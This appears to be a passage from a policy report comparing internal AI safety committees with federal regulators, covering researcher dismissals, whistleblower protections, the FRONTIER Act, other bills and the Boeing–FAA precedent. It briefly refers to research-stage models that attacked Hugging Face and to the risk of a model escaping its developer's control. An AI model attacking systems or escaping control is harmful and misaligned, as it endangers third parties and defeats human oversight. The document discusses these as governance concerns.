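On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that an internal investigation had found that they broke rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

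The researchers dispute this in their open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies. They wrote that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, when the company was still developing its policies, and had tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and said senior people at OpenAI supported this. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She said the company's IT staff failed to remove her access when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

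They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors and to state clearly how employees may work with those assessors. They also worried that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the investigation's findings. The committee could ask for them, but OpenAI does not seem to have said whether the committee did. Even if every dismissal was justified, the committee lost three people who knew the company's safety problems well, and others may now hesitate to contact it. A statute could require management to notify the committee before dismissing senior safety staff, and let members interview the employee and read the file. It could also require the committee's consent to the dismissal, as Facebook's privacy order does for compliance officers.

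California's SB 53 gives some protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

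The law protects an employee's report only if it goes to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague covered by the same law who can investigate or correct the problem. METR is not on that list, and the members of OpenAI's committee may not be either, because they sit on the nonprofit's board and do not manage the company's staff. A court might read the law generously, but employees need to know whether they are protected before they send a warning. Lawmakers could add the safety committee and its staff to the list in one sentence, and could also extend the protection to engineers who do not work mainly on risk.

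Other laws give whistleblowers only limited protection. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects its employees if they report fraud against shareholders, but a dangerous model involves such fraud only if the company misled investors about it. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

### Leaks, security and a second bureaucracy

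Developers have good reasons to limit who sees their research, because details of a training method could help a rival and details of a weak safeguard could help an attacker. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models. In May, they probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believed they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

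The committee's staff could work on the company's premises, using its devices, as Transluce's assessors will, and would rarely need a copy of the model. Eight more people with access would be a small addition at a company with thousands of employees. The company would have to keep records of who opened which files, but managers should not be able to search those records to identify an employee who tipped off the committee.

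The other common objection is that the committee's staff would become a second safety department, repeating tests and asking for reports that distract the people doing the work. The staff would repeat a sample of tests deliberately, to find errors in the originals. The law can limit other duplication by requiring the committee to use existing records where it can and its staff to work alongside the company's testers from the start.

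A harder problem is that some of the necessary methods do not exist yet, and more staff cannot supply them. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is immature and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. She also worried about relying on evaluators' private judgment. A committee that reads secret evidence and announces only its vote is open to the same objection. It could partly address this by publishing its reasons and as much of the evidence as security allows, so that researchers outside the company can challenge the method even when they cannot see every result.

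## An internal committee or approval by a regulator

A well-informed internal committee can identify a dangerous model during training, months before any public official does. But it can block only its own company's releases, so a rival could still release an equally dangerous model. A regulator can stop every developer in the country if it learns of the danger in time and has the legal power to act. No federal statute yet gives an American agency a power designed for this, though several bills in Congress would.

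### How the two compare

| | Committee inside the company | Public regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can order a halt the day it hears of a problem | Usually needs a legal finding that will survive in court |
| Information | Unedited results during training, if staff share them | Whatever the law lets it demand |
| Expertise | Knows one company's models well | Can compare developers, but competes with them for staff |
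| Incentives | A delay costs the company that pays the members | Fears blame for a disaster, but may face political pressure to hurry |
| Legitimacy | The public has no say in its decisions | Answers to elected officials and courts |
| Capture | A company need win over only a few people | The industry or the White House can win over one office that covers everybody |

The best argument for a committee is that it can act well before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still at the research stage, so a regulator that tested models shortly before release would not have seen them. A committee with authority over training could have stopped the tests if staff had told it about the warning signs. A committee also needs less proof than a regulator, since its members can hold a model back simply because the testing was poor.

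The best argument for a regulator is that one company's caution doesn't protect the public from other companies' models. Suppose five developers train models with the same dangerous ability, and each has a committee with a 90% chance of refusing release. If the committees decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that the ability reaches the public. A regulator with the same 90% chance of refusing, making one decision for all five companies, would reduce that to 10%.

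Central decisions also make wrongful refusals more harmful. If the ability is harmless and each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing it, at least one of the five committees will almost certainly allow it, but the regulator would keep it from everyone 10% of the time. The case for a regulator is therefore much stronger for dangers that a single release could cause than for ordinary product faults.

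Some people also object to the company deciding at all, however well it decides. In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. A better committee would not fully satisfy them, because the people a model might harm would still have no say in the committee's decisions.

### The FRONTIER Act

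Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess developers' safety practices. A developer would have to retain an IVO if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

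The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would examine internal use as well as public release. It would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it decided that a favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have to report that within seven days.

An IVO would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds. Weighing risk against benefits allows more risk from more useful models, so a committee or regulator that had to keep the risk below a fixed level might refuse a model that an IVO would accept.

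The IVO itself couldn't stop a model. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. With or without a referral, the Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use.

The order would at first be provisional, based on a preliminary judgment, and would take effect when the developer received it. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too immediate to wait. After receiving the order, the developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing and would have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, so the Secretary would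 have five days left to issue a final one.

A final order would last 90 days, so the two orders together could hold a model for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. No court could review the provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional claims. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the final order would normally stay in force during the case. The court could overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

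These powers are strong, but they are for emergencies. Developers would not need permission to release a model. According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, they would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks before or when they deployed it, so the government might first read about a model on the day it launched. The Secretary also couldn't block a model just because its tests were unconvincing. A committee could, so it would still have a substantial role under this bill.

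Like California's law, the bill would require developers' frameworks to cover release decisions, internal use and internal governance, though it does not mention committees. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for each. An ambitious Under Secretary might use that power to require an independent committee, but would face much the same legal objection as New York's AI office.

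It is unclear whether the new office could do all this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions and then gives it a long list of duties. The office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for IVOs. Once the first suitable IVO was licensed, developers would have up to a year to retain one, so the checks might not start until about eighteen months after the bill became law.

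Under the bill, an IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on IVOs' independence from the industry. But developers would still choose their own IVOs, so they could shop for lenient ones, a concern Congress also had about research ethics boards.

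Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported in December that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and would not override stronger state laws. The July text would have barred states from imposing their own rules on AI developers about transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks.

### Approval, evaluators and courts

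Other proposals differ mainly in who must act first, the developer or the government.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer has no approval to release it |
| SAFE AI Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Serious and immediate danger |
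| Senate leaders' talks | The government | The model is unsafe, by a test still under discussion |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable and imminent risk of severe harm from certain causes |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. If officials are slow or unsure, a model stays unreleased under an approval rule but goes on sale under an emergency power. An approval rule therefore protects better against a danger nobody has yet proved, but it also delays every safe model.

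The rule would also depend on the capacity of the officials applying it. In comments on an earlier blueprint for federal checks on AI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that such a gate binds only as far as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, allows. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The institute also noted that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

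Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer take a different approach in the SAFE AI Act. When they published an outline on 19 November, Jacobs (2026) said the act would include civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes". The later discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would remove much of a committee's advantage in information. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

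Congress has also considered a federal AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release, but opponents blocked that bill in September 2026. The board's testers would have had about three times as long as a committee, which might reasonably take two weeks or so over its final vote. Early access would have done little about harm from models still in training or in internal use.

The same month, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating another bill with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drew on Reuters' account of the talks. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block certain unsafe models, and let companies challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or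 who should run the safety tests.

Two narrower bills address practical problems that any regulator or committee would face. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, according to Rep. Whitesides, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. This would help officials notice a danger that arises before release.

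### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of deaths, injuries or damage above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the results.

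These terms resemble the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure is much weaker. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue an order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, added that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

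The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. He thought the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now, because it would also restrict what state legislatures and courts could do.

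A reasonable argument for involving judges is that an official who can shut down a company's main product might use that power to punish the company for political reasons. Hashim thought Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. But a judge new to the case would be slow and would know less about the model than the evaluators or a safety committee. The FRONTIER Act's arrangement seems better because the order takes effect first and the government must then defend it.

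Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies the company had promoted since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim also credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on three subjects that a safety committee would want rules on: company security, containment failures and AI that automates research.

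### What the executive branch does now

The White House has so far relied on cooperation. An executive order from June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of advanced models' effects on cybersecurity. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that it also ordered a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity that works with the industry voluntarily. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* noted that the order works through existing institutions, such as the National Security Agency and the Treasury. Officials who find a danger during a review can ask the developer to wait, but developers can decline to be reviewed.

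Developers also reached a voluntary accord in September. ARI and its allies welcomed the companies' recent transparency commitments as a step forward, but argued that the companies themselves decide how far those commitments go.

A company that sells to federal agencies or fears angering them can still feel strong pressure to comply with a government request. Informal pressure follows no published standard and leaves the company without a clear decision to appeal. The FRONTIER Act would give the executive branch a new power to issue emergency orders, but it would also make those orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

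Until Congress acts, a committee could somewhat strengthen the voluntary system of government review. A developer could give its committee the right to decide whether a model goes to government reviewers, so that the chief executive could not decide alone to skip the review.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has long let aircraft makers' employees do some of its certification work, because it lacks the staff to check every part of every design. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees could make findings on the FAA's behalf, while an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. Boeing paid and managed these employees, although they were supposed to represent the government when doing this work.

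The arrangement had advantages. The employees knew the aircraft far better than visiting inspectors could, and they could raise a problem while engineers could still change the design. Supporters of safety committees make the same argument for them. American airlines also had a very good safety record while the FAA relied on delegation.

The FAA's practice of letting Boeing employees represent it failed badly with the 737 MAX. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the aircraft's new flight control software unexpectedly pushed the nose down, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. The software later contributed to both of the aircraft's fatal crashes. Investigators for the House transportation committee found in 2020 that some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the agency. They also cited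 a 2016 survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and to assign its own staff to advise them. Congress also introduced penalties for managers who interfere. The expert panel that reported on Boeing in 2024 still found that the company could retaliate against these employees through pay and furlough decisions.

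Delegation also made the FAA depend on what Boeing's employees chose to report. An AI regulator could become dependent in the same way if the law let a safety committee's approval replace the regulator's. People paid by the company would then be doing public work, and officials might stop looking closely. Evaluators employed by the government, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would avoid most of this problem, though years in the same office could still make them too trusting.

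### Ways to combine them

A law could make a qualifying committee a condition of a licence to train frontier models. Officials would check the committee's members, staff and minutes, and could suspend the licence if the committee stopped working properly. This would need far fewer officials than approving every model, but they might end up inspecting paperwork while a weak committee followed the correct procedures and still approved dangerous models.

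A less burdensome arrangement would be to notify the regulator of every dissent. If one member out of five voted against a release, the regulator would receive that member's reasons and the developer would wait a week before releasing the model. British nuclear sites must report rejected advice, but this rule would go further by requiring a report of any disagreement, even when the committee as a whole approved. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could respond by ordering a new assessment from an IVO. Members might dissent less often if they knew that doing so would involve the government, so the law should keep their names out of the public version of the dissent.

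A regulator could also approve the committee's members, as the FAA now does with Boeing's representatives. That would stop a company from filling the committee with friends. It would also give an administration a way to keep out its critics, so the regulator should be able to reject only candidates who fail published tests of independence or competence.

The outside verifier could work for the committee instead of management. The FRONTIER Act would send each IVO report to the Under Secretary and "the very large frontier developer", which in practice probably means its managers. A small amendment could let the committee choose the IVO and receive its report directly, much as an audit committee hires the auditor. The Under Secretary should still get a copy at the same time, in case the committee does not act on the report.

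*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish a common scale of hazards within six months, with safeguards for each level, and that independent examiners inside the companies check those safeguards. The proposal draws on bank supervision, nuclear oversight and the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also wanted the law to require independent monitors inside AI companies. A public scale would help a committee as much as the examiners, because members could compare a model with a standard that management had not written.

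These measures can be combined fairly easily. A committee might refuse a model in training based on an IVO's report, and its refusal would be final within the company. If it approved a release by four votes to one, the regulator would receive the dissent and have a week to act. If all five members approved, the regulator could still stop the model, and the developer could not use the vote as a defence.

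A committee can't replace a regulator, because it has no authority over rival companies and no public mandate. But a regulator would need its own staff inside the companies to do the committee's early work. Lawmakers could require committees first, since companies can appoint members within months, while a new agency is still hiring and writing its rules. Developers might then cite their committees as a reason not to create the agency, so the same law should create both and set a date by which the regulator must be ready.
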